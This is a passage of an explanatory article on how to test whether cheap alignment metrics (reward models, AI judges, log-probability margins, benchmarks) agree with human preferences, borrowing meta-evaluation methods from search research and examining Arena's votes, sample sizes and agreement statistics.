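# How to tell whether a cheap alignment metric tracks what people actually prefer

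## What cheap alignment metrics are and how search research learned to test metrics

An alignment metric is a procedure that scores a language model or its answers for how well they match human preferences, without asking people each time. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write answers to requests called prompts. Most prompts have no single correct answer. Someone who asks for a cover letter could get ten acceptable ones and still like one best, so a developer who wants to know whether a new model beats the old one has to find out which answers people prefer. "Alignment" here means a model's general ability to follow instructions and give helpful, high-quality answers, which includes more than safety, as in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025).

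Asking people what they prefer is slow and expensive, because every new version of a model produces new answers that somebody has to read. Cheap metrics replace those readers with an easily computed number, which is assumed to move together with what people would have said. Checking that assumption, which can be wrong, is called meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation metric. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have done this for decades because they also rank their systems with a stand-in for users.

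### Votes, and how they become a ranking

The best-known collection of human judgments about chatbots comes from Arena, a public website that opened in the spring of 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its main mode. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for the first answer or the second, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. The site picks the two models and shows their names only after the vote. If a visitor votes after learning the names, the vote does not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

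In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because a crowd of strangers shares no grading rubric. Two visitors might give the same answer a 7 and a 9, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. The votes also have weaknesses, and Liu and colleagues use them as a gold standard for lack of a better one.

A pile of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking. To get one, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

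P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the fitted gap a − b is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. The odds depend only on the gap (adding 5 to both strengths changes nothing), so the usual practice is to fix one model's strength at zero. Published ratings convert the gap to a chess-style scale, on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one and 0.41 becomes about 70 points.

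Gaps between models are often smaller than a leaderboard suggests. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* released the site's ranking code with a worked example on public votes. In that example, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with a rating of 1124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked tenth with 1061. Under the formula, a 63-point gap means the top model wins 59% of its votes against the tenth.

With two models the formula only restates the vote count, but with more it can predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. If A beats B with odds of 1.5, and B beats C with odds of 1.5, the formula implies that A beats C with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. This assumes that people's preferences combine in this way, which would be false if voters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chiang and colleagues use a robust estimate of the error, which keeps the confidence intervals valid for the best-fitting strengths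 even when the assumption is wrong, but one strength per model may still describe the votes poorly. They also weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair, so that frequent pairings do not dominate.

This takes a lot of votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model joins the leaderboard. At two judgments a minute, the pace of people who assess search results, 1,000 votes would take one person a full working day for each candidate model (a model under comparison). Votes on long answers would take more time, because reading two of them takes longer than 30 seconds.

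### Four kinds of cheap metric

**Probabilities from the candidate itself.** A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. It can therefore assign a probability to any finished answer, including one that somebody else wrote. Take a set of prompts, each with one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. For prompt x and answer y with T tokens, the score is the average log-probability per token:

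S(x, y) = (1/T) × [log P(token 1 | x) + log P(token 2 | x, token 1) + … ].

Without the division by T, shorter answers would tend to score higher, because each additional token multiplies in another probability below one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score. The preference margin is the average, across pairs, of the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If the preferred answer scores −1.1 and the rejected one −1.4, the pair counts as a success for ranking accuracy and contributes a difference of 0.3 to the average.

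*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which a model orders 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly. The model's ranking accuracy is 0.72, and if the pairs were drawn independently, the true value is within about 0.043 of that with 95% confidence. Li stresses that 0.72 is agreement with this particular set of pairs. Pairs about mathematics and pairs about safety define different targets, so more data from one will not measure the other.

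The margin involves no randomness and needs no judge, and *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports it beside a judged win rate for that reason. It takes only two passes through the candidate per pair and incurs no judge's fee, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Because the candidate never writes anything, the metric measures whether the model assigns high probability to good answers it is given, while people care about the answers it would have produced.

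**Reward-model scores.** A reward model is a second model, trained on preference data to give any answer a number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training rule from Bradley–Terry, with answers in place of competitors. For a preferred answer with score r₁ and a rejected one with score r₂, training lowers the loss

−log [1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))].

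If the reward model scores the human's choice 2 and the other answer 1, it gives the human's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. To use the reward model as a metric, a tester has each candidate answer the same prompts and averages its scores. The prompts must be the same because the loss compares only answers to one prompt, so training doesn't establish whether a 2 on a poem is better than a 1 on a tax question. Scoring takes one pass of the reward model per answer, on the tester's own hardware. Developers mostly build reward models to train other models, and Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy objective.

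**Win rates from an AI judge.** An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or says which of two answers is better. The candidate and a fixed baseline model both answer every prompt in a prompt set, and the judge picks a winner each time:

win rate = prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate / all prompts.

AlpacaEval does this with 805 prompts and Arena-Hard with 500 harder, more technical ones. Liu and colleagues put the judge's fees at about $10 per candidate for AlpacaEval and $20 for Arena-Hard. Their own version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the Arena-Hard prompts, cost about $2, even though it showed the judge every pair in both orders, because the order can change the verdict. These are 2025 prices.

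**Judge-free benchmarks.** The last kind replaces the judging of open-ended answers with a test that is easy to mark. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, many of them about format. MixEval matches real user queries to similar questions in existing benchmarks and marks the candidate against their answer keys, for about 10 cents a model. AlignEval, built by Liu and colleagues, makes the candidate the judge. The candidate picks the better answer in each of 2,671 stored pairs and is scored on how often it agrees with labels that a strong model supplied beforehand. Because the labels already exist, testing a new candidate incurs no fees.

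Liu and colleagues tested whether models that judge answers well also write good ones. They ranked 15 models in both roles, using GPT-4o as the authority on each. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order, of 0.97 on the Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on the AlpacaEval prompts. This is decent evidence that the two abilities go together, with GPT-4o standing in for people. However, nobody had trained these models for the test, and Liu and colleagues concede that a developer could tune a model to judge well and raise its score without improving its answers.

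New metrics of this sort appear often, sometimes in the same paper as a method that scores well on them. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, proposed PrefHit and PrefRecall to replace costly win rates and reported that their new training method came out ahead on both. They compared the two metrics with traditional ones in an appendix. Search researchers had to work out for themselves how much a comparison of this kind should show.

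### The test collection, from Cranfield to TREC

A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents, ideally with the most relevant first. Retrieval researchers build test collections so that they can compare engines without recruiting users every time. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) lists the parts of a test collection: a set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what a user wants to find) and a set of relevance judgments that record which documents answer which topics. Each system searches for every topic, and the combined result lists are called a run. A measure then computes a score from the run and the judgments. For instance, precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant.

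The idea goes back to librarians arguing about catalogues. In the 1950s, two groups each indexed the same 15,000 entries and judged relevance for themselves, but their judgments differed so much that they undermined the comparison. Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, responded by centralising the judgments. For his second Cranfield collection, in the 1960s, he asked researchers who had recently published papers to write down the question behind their paper and rate its references for relevance. His students checked all 1,400 documents against each of the roughly 220 questions, and the researchers judged whatever the students found.

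Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, recalls that by 1990 the method had two problems. Research groups used different data and measures, and commercial operators doubted that results from a thousand or so documents would hold for their much larger collections. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responded with the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, which has run since 1992. Its standard collections had 50 topics and 800,000 to a million documents, far too many to judge in full, so TREC used pooling. For each topic, assessors read only the documents that at least one participating system had ranked in its top 100 or so, and scoring treated all other documents as not relevant. This still required about 73,000 judgments a year, which Sanderson calculates as just over 75 person-days of work.

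The field began to test its measures for several reasons, the most obvious being that they gave conflicting results. TREC's scoring program prints about 85 numbers for a single run. When one TREC experiment enlarged the collection, precision in the top 20 went up, but mean average precision, which takes in every relevant document in the collection, did not change. Both numbers were correct, because the larger collection helps someone who reads only the first page of results but not a patent searcher who must find everything. A researcher who reports only one of them is therefore evaluating the system for one kind of user, perhaps without noticing.

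Critics also pushed search researchers to test their metrics. Voorhees writes in *The Evolution of Cranfield* that the method drew fierce criticism from the start. Critics argued that because people disagree about relevance, scores based on one assessor's opinion mean little. NIST replied that a test collection gives relative scores, not absolute ones, and that disagreement among assessors matters only if it changes which system scores higher.

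TREC had the data to test that reply. It had archived nearly 500 runs that participants submitted to its main task over seven years, so anyone could rescore old runs with a different measure or a different set of judgments and see what changed. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, rescored runs with different judgments and found that the ranking of systems hardly changed. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, examined the measures and found that with precision at 10, researchers would need many more than TREC's standard 50 queries, or a very large difference in scores, before concluding that two methods really differ.

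### What carries over to language models

Most of the pieces have a counterpart.

| Information retrieval | Language models | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Prompt | One request from the sample on which the comparison rests |
| Run | Candidate model (strictly, its answers to the prompt set) | What the test ranks |
| Relevance judgment | Preference label | One human opinion |
| Pool | Set of judged answers | The part of the output that people have looked at |

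The comparison with search is imperfect, partly because relevance labels are easier to reuse. Once an assessor has marked a document as relevant to a topic, that label can be used to score every later system that retrieves the document. A language model writes a new text each time, so a label on last month's answer doesn't directly measure the quality of this month's. Cheap alignment metrics handle this in two ways. Reward models and AI judges predict the label that a person would have given. Ranking accuracy and AlignEval reuse the old answers and their labels but change the task given to the candidate model. Both approaches rely on an extra inference that precision at 10 does not need, and that inference can be wrong.

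Preference labels also differ from relevance judgments in that each one compares two answers instead of judging a single document. Judging 20 candidates separately takes 20 marks per prompt, but labeling every pair takes 190 comparisons, so the human reference (the body of human judgments against which a tester checks a metric) normally has gaps. Retrieval researchers have also argued over whether to collect relative or absolute judgments. Sanderson cites one early study in which groups of judges agreed almost perfectly on the relative order of documents, and another that found absolute judgments more reliable.

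So the methods need some adapting, and few people have been doing it. Reward models and evaluation metrics both score the quality of generated text, and Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, measured how far research on each draws on the other. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field and year, and sorted the cited papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40% of citations in reward-model papers stayed inside the field, compared with 15 to 20% in metrics papers. Sorting by keyword is imprecise, and the sample of papers on AI judges was too small to conclude much (at most 43 in any year), but the pattern held every year. Information retrieval drew 5% or less of the citations each year.

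The separation can lead researchers to miss useful comparisons. Gehrmann ran a 2022 translation metric, tiny by current standards, on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark whose creators had not tried such a metric. The results were mixed. The metric beat the benchmark's two best language models on translation from English into Chinese, with 86% against 80% and 79%, and came within a point of the better one on English into German. It lost on translation into English, by 12 points from German and 18 from Chinese.

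Some traffic has started from the other side. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, put their field's standard questions to AI judges of search results, among them whether a judge has discriminative power, the ability to tell close competitors apart. For alignment metrics in general, a validation has to answer these:

- Whose judgments, on which prompts, make up the human reference?
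- Does the metric agree with those people, both about single answers and about the order of whole models?
- Can it tell two candidate models apart when the difference between them is small?
- Would the conclusion survive a new prompt set or a different judge?
- How far do missing human judgments bias the result, and in whose favour?
- Do models that score well help people get done what they came to do?
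- Does the metric still track preferences once developers use it to select or train models?

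## Choosing the human judgments to check against

Before collecting any votes, a tester has to decide what the metric is supposed to get right. Developers make at least four different claims for cheap metrics: that a metric can pick the better of two answers, correctly rank very unequal models, correctly rank nearly equal ones, or track one model through training by scoring its checkpoints (copies saved along the way). A metric can do one of these well and another badly, so each claim needs its own human data.

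*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that an automatic benchmark for long research reports agreed with experts more on the ranking of systems than on individual reports. Five experts ranked reports from three systems at a time, which gave 600 pairs of reports across six systems and 200 questions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.40 for the order of the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Much of the disagreement over the order of systems came from one system, Elicit, because the experts tended to rank its reports lower than the benchmark did. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rose to 0.70.

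The choice of systems also matters. Agreement was much higher when Hwang and colleagues kept only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. Passing this kind of test shows that a metric can separate good systems from bad ones, but most people who consult a leaderboard are choosing among good models.

Testing a claim about single answers requires many pairs of answers with several votes on each, and the number of models that wrote them hardly matters. Testing a claim about very unequal models requires only a few dozen votes per pair of models, but it requires many models. Six models form only 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes tau by 0.13. Testing a claim about nearly equal models requires thousands of votes per pair.

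Human judgments are harder to find for checkpoints of a single model, because public leaderboards mostly list finished models from different companies. A metric could rank those models correctly and still miss small changes between two checkpoints, so the tester has to collect votes comparing the checkpoints directly. It makes sense to start with checkpoints far apart in training, where people can see a difference, and then move to closer ones until the votes no longer show a clear preference.

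### How many votes one comparison needs

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in a share p of cases. If the models are equal, p is 50%. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power: the tester accepts a 5% chance of announcing a winner between equal models and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For independent votes without ties, the number needed is about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

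The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. If p is 60%, the numerator is about 1.94 and the denominator is 0.01, so the tester needs 194 votes. As the models get closer, the numerator hardly changes, but the denominator shrinks with the square of the gap between p and 50%, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many votes.

| True win rate | Gap on the chess-style scale | Votes needed |
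|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 points | about 30 |
| 60% | 70 points | 194 |
| 55% | 35 points | about 780 |
| 52% | 14 points | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 points | about 19,600 |

The last row matters in practice because, in the public Arena example described earlier, 63 points separated the first model from the tenth, an average of 7 points between neighbours. Results against shared opponents reduce the number of direct votes needed, but a human reference of ordinary size still can't determine the exact order of the top ten. A tester therefore shouldn't mark a metric down for swapping two models that the votes can't separate.

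These counts are also low estimates. If 30% of voters call a tie and the tester drops those votes, the tester needs to collect about 1,110 votes to get 780 decisive ones. Votes on the same prompt aren't independent, so ten votes on each of 78 prompts give less information about new prompts than one vote on each of 780.

Expert votes quickly become expensive. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts earned $31 an hour on average and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, or about 16 minutes per pair. At that rate, 780 votes on two fairly close systems would cost about $6,400.

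### Whose votes, and how to count them

Hiring a crowd is cheaper than hiring trained assessors, but the crowd may have different preferences. *Mix and Match (2018)* compared the majority vote of crowd workers with the judgments of NIST's assessors on two search collections. They agreed on 65% of judgments in the first collection and 80% in the second. In the first, the crowd called 69% of the documents relevant and the assessors only 54%, so much of the disagreement came from the crowd being more lenient. Weighting the workers by their estimated reliability raised agreement slightly, to 70% and 81%. Adding more workers brings the majority vote closer to the crowd's overall opinion, which is useful only if the metric is meant to predict that opinion.

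Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts for a metric meant to stand in for general users, and true experts for a metric meant to judge technical detail. They had experts judge reports on questions near their own field, and then reports on questions the experts had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The benchmark matched 65.0% of the overall preferences in the first setting and 57.3% in the second, but with only 60 and 75 pairs, the gap could easily be chance. When the experts reviewed cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about which passages were relevant, they switched to the judge's answer more often on questions near their field than on their own questions.

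The tester must also decide whether to buy one vote per pair of answers or several. If the metric will be used to rank models, a vote on a new prompt usually adds more information than a second vote on an old one. If it will be used to judge single answers, several votes per pair are worth the money because they show which pairs have a clear winner and which divide people.

The way ties are counted can change the results a lot. Suppose that out of 100 votes between models A and B, A wins 40, B wins 20 and 40 are ties. Arena's rule counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*), so A wins 60% and leads by 70 rating points. If ties are dropped, as Arena has also suggested, A wins 67% and leads by 120 points.

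The rule for counting ties has an even larger effect on reported agreement. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counted as disagreement. Agreement rose to 82.9% under a more lenient rule for those cases. Hwang and colleagues describe the lenient rule as half credit, but half credit alone couldn't raise 55.0% above 77.5%. A metric that gives numerical scores also needs a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie, and the tester should set it before looking at the results.

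### The noise ceiling

When people disagree, no metric can agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement any metric could reach with a particular human reference.

When 70% of people prefer one answer in a pair and 30% prefer the other, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3², the chance that both are in the majority or both in the minority). A perfect metric would always choose the majority's answer, so it would match a random person 70% of the time. A metric can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being superhuman. Checking against the majority of three votes instead of a single vote raises the ceiling from 70% to 78%, and using five votes raises it to 84%. Comparing one metric's 75% against single votes with another's 80% against five-vote majorities therefore shows very little about which metric is better.

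Hwang and colleagues found that their benchmark matched the experts on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts matched each other (55.0%). The benchmark still had room to improve, because it matched the experts only 62.4% of the time on pairs where they agreed, and disagreement between experts can't explain those errors. Anyone who says that a metric is "as good as a human" should also report how often it matches the experts when they agree.

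Search researchers have also treated human agreement as a limit on performance. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote Voorhees's practical upper bound of 65% precision at 65% recall (the share of all relevant documents that a system retrieves), which is the level at which people agree with one another. They add that some systems reportedly do considerably better. Those systems learn from a reviewer's feedback as they go, so a likely explanation is that they pick up that reviewer's idea of relevance, which a second person wouldn't share.

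A score above the human level can also be a sign of overfitting. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new people judge the documents in a popular 2019 collection, then scored their judgments against the official ones as if they were a search engine's results. The new judges' averaged judgments scored 0.81 on nDCG@10, which rates the top ten results and has a maximum of 1. The best modern systems already score 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may have fitted the official assessors' quirks.

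A metric can score high because it predicts the majority well or because it has learned the habits of particular judges. Testing it on new votes from people who contributed nothing to its training data can show which. Its score should drop on those votes if it learned the earlier judges' habits, and otherwise stay about the same.

### Can disagreement cancel out?

As described earlier, disagreement between assessors hardly changed the ranking of search systems. For the fourth TREC conference, NIST collected three independent sets of judgments, with one primary and two secondary assessors for each topic. Voorhees explains in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the experiment used 48 topics and repeatedly ranked the submitted runs with different combinations of the three sets. The judgments for each topic could come from any of the three sets, so there were 3⁴⁸ possible combinations.

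The assessors disagreed a lot. Parry and colleagues put the overlap between assessors' judgments at around 0.4, where 1 means complete agreement. Even so, NIST reports a mean tau of 0.938 between the resulting rankings of systems, so about 97% of pairs of systems came out in the same order. Results were similar with other topics, other measures, and group opinions instead of individual ones.

This works because much of the disagreement affects all systems alike. A lenient assessor marks more documents as relevant, which raises nearly every system's score without changing their order. Random errors mostly average out over topics. Disagreement is likely to change the ranking only when an assessor's opinions consistently favour one system over another.

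The result mostly holds on modern collections. Parry and colleagues used 43 topics with short passages, four grades of relevance and no written description of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval academics were the new assessors. Agreement on the four grades was very low, but the new and old rankings of systems had a tau of 0.897. It is unclear whether this is a decline, because Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for the older study, while NIST lists 0.938. Systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank more than the others, and some that used GPT-4o dropped significantly.

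Preference votes probably don't deserve the same confidence. A vote already compares two answers, so there is no general leniency to cancel out. If a voter likes long answers, every vote they cast helps the wordier model, and adding more voters with the same taste won't average out that bias.

Chatbot prompts also rarely come with the written criteria that TREC gave its assessors. Parry and colleagues found how much such criteria matter with the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, another imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions, and their agreement was close to random. Any panel that labels chatbot prompts written by other people would have the same problem. It is less serious on Arena, because the person who typed the prompt usually casts the vote.

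To check whether disagreement cancels out in a particular set of votes, a tester can split the voters at random into two halves, rank the models with each half, and see how much the rankings differ by chance. The tester can then split the voters by a known difference, such as experts and non-experts, and see whether the rankings differ more. Both splits require a record of who cast each vote, which is a reason to ask for voter identifiers, even anonymous ones, before collecting any votes.

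### What is wrong with Arena's votes

For claims about whole models, testers often use Arena's ranking as the human reference. Arena (2026) had collected more than 82 million votes by the end of June. More votes reduce only random error, though, and the main criticisms are about how models and votes enter the ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million Arena votes on 243 models. Its main criticism is that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the best of many scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Cohere, which employs several of the researchers and competes on the leaderboard, tried this with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored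 between them.

Arena replied that the difference between the two copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That's true, but noise is also why picking the best of several scores inflates the result. The intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With 27 identical copies and the same number of votes on each, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

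The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that such numbers depend on how much spread the simulation assumes between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. The simulated figures are hard to rely on, but even 11 points is more than the average gap between neighbours in the top ten of the public example, so the effect could reorder close models until enough new votes come in.

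Arena also denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It promised clearer rules. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and the tag stays until enough new votes come in, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The developer and blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped the most interesting point, that companies could withdraw their weaker versions without leaving a public record.

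Testers should also confirm that the votes and the metric refer to the same version of a model. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the publicly available version separately. Someone who ran a metric on the public model and compared the result with votes for the customised one would have been comparing two different models.

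Ratings of retired models are also a problem because they rest on old votes, often on different prompts and against different opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 243 models and found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of them without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. It is safer to validate the metric on models that were on the site at the same time.

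Huang and colleagues raised a different worry, that removing very few votes could change the winner. Their method estimates how much each vote influences the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and fits the ranking again. In an older public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003% of the data) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the model that moved up to first had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th.

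Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 votes for the two whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a leaderboard hides by listing them as first and second. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games likewise swapped the top two teams.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions judged by experts, was much sturdier. It took 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, to change the winner. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the better questions probably explain this. Another explanation is that MT-bench had only six models, whose scores may have been further apart. Huang and colleagues also found that the size of the gaps affects how easily a ranking flips. Testing whether experts make a ranking sturdier would require comparing experts and a crowd on the same models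 and prompts.

Arena's votes also change over time. Its changelog lists filters that remove repeated prompts, attempts to make a model reveal its name, and voters with statistically odd patterns. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats converted into comparisons. Those chats have longer and harder prompts, and their votes contain no ties. A validation should give the dates of its votes, because the Arena rankings from 2024 and late 2026 measure somewhat different things.

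Some published references are generated automatically rather than by people. Since 30 July, Arena (2026) has shown automatic scores, called AutoEval, for models still waiting for human votes. Researchers also use automatic preferences when they have more models than people could judge. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) started from 4,576 models and used reward models to supply the "target preferences". That is reasonable for studying whether old benchmarks can be reweighted to match a given ranking. But a metric that matches such a reference has matched another automatic metric, and the two may share the same mistakes.

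### Style and facts

Voters can be swayed by how an answer looks. Surge AI, which has a stake in the matter because it sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says people vote for confident, well-formatted answers over correct ones. The 52% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often Surge's own reviewers disagree with each other, but the concern is common enough that Arena offers adjusted rankings.

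One way to adjust for style is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c × d)).

Here d is a difference in style, such as how much longer A's answer is, and c is the effect of that difference, estimated from the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes, a total gap of 0.41, and longer answers account for 0.20 of it. The adjusted gap is 0.21, so we would expect A to win only 55% of votes against answers of equal length.

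Similarly, Arena added terms to correct two biases in the votes from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company that had written the earlier part of the chat. The style correction doesn't carry over from one use to another. Arena found in 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chats, and it went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

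The formula adjusts for length whether an answer is padded or explains more, so the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate than the raw one. Arena itself says that rewarding style isn't wrong, since clear communication is part of a good answer. The raw votes are the right reference for a claim about what people choose, and the adjusted ones for a claim about what they would choose if the answers looked alike. Reporting both is useful because a metric that simply rewards length will match the raw votes better than the adjusted ones.

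In July 2026 Arena added an adjustment for factual accuracy, which users can switch on. As Arena describes it, software extracts the checkable claims from each answer, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle", and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one. Arena then fits one set of ratings to both the human votes and the factuality battles, giving the battles a default weight of 25%.

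The exercise covered more than two million claims, and about 87% of those in ordinary text chats were true. Across models, preference and factuality were only weakly correlated, and most of the top models fell as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tended to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or hold steady. So people's votes miss important differences in factual accuracy, although how much they miss depends on how well the search agents check facts.

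The adjusted ranking can mislead someone validating an alignment metric, because a quarter of its weight comes from software. If the metric is an AI judge, part of the test would compare one AI system's ratings with another's. It is cleaner to set the factuality weight to zero, test the metric against the human votes alone, and check separately whether it gives high scores to false answers.

### When people want different things

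All these choices assume that a single set of judgments represents the whole population of users, which Voorhees lists among the assumptions behind test collections. This assumption can fail badly for chatbots.

Suppose 60% of users want detailed answers and prefer model A to model B 80% of the time. The other 40% want short answers and prefer B 80% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the votes, a lead of about 42 points on the Elo scale. The leaderboard would show A as slightly better, even though every user has a strong preference, most for A and a large minority for B. If the site attracted the two groups in the opposite proportions, B would lead by the same margin, with no change in the models or in anyone's taste.

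Suppose half the users rank three models A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. The votes on each pair then split evenly, so all three models tie. A metric that reported a three-way tie would match the average perfectly but be useless to every user.

Experts also differ in this way, at least in small samples. Hwang and colleagues asked five experts each for an overall ranking and for separate ratings of relevance, coverage and citations. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Five people are too few to show how common such differences are or whether experts fall into groups, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement testers treat as noise is a stable difference in what people value.

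Interpreting the noise ceiling requires knowing why voters disagree. If 30% of voters disagree with the majority because they misread an answer, the metric should ignore their votes. If they disagree because they want something else, a metric that predicts the majority will be wrong for the same 30% every time. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people can't distinguish these cases, but collecting votes from each person on many prompts can, because mistakes vary from prompt to prompt while tastes persist.

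Arena's category rankings help only partly, because they divide prompts by subject, and two lawyers with the same legal question can still want different answers. Arena publishes separate leaderboards for eight occupational fields and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. A tester who suspects that users are divided should ask voters a few questions about themselves and what they want from an answer, then report how well the metric agrees with the votes in each group. Even the smallest group needs enough votes to support a conclusion. At a 55% win rate, that means about 780 votes per group for each pair of models, so it helps to decide in advance which groups matter.

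## Measuring agreement with people

Once a tester has the human judgments, they need to summarize how well the metric matches those judgments as a number. Accuracy and Cohen's kappa measure answer-level agreement, which is how often the metric gives the higher score to whichever of two answers people prefer. Rank correlations measure model-level agreement, which is how closely the metric's ranking of candidate models matches the human ranking. A metric can do well on any of these and still be unsuitable for the tester's purpose, so it helps to know what each number leaves out.

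### Agreement on single answers

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric picks the answer that people preferred. It is easy to understand, but it depends on how lopsided the votes are. Suppose people compare a strong model with a weak one on 100 prompts and prefer the strong model's answer 80 times. A metric that always picks the strong model's answer, regardless of content, is 80% accurate.

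Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let P_o be the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often the metric and the people choose each option. Then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

For the metric that always picks the strong model, chance agreement is 80%, so kappa is 0. A second metric could also be right on 80 of the 100 prompts while picking the strong model on 80 and the weak one on 20. Its chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and its kappa would be 0.375. Both metrics have the same accuracy, but only the second responds to differences between individual answers.

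This correction works only if the tester labels the options by model. Testers often shuffle the two answers and record whether the first or the second won. People and the metric then each pick "first" about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. The metric that always picks the strong model now gets a kappa of 0.60, even though it doesn't use the text of the answers. Kappa also changes with the mix of votes. An accuracy of 80% can give a kappa of 0.375 on lopsided pairs and 0.60 on evenly split ones, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare.

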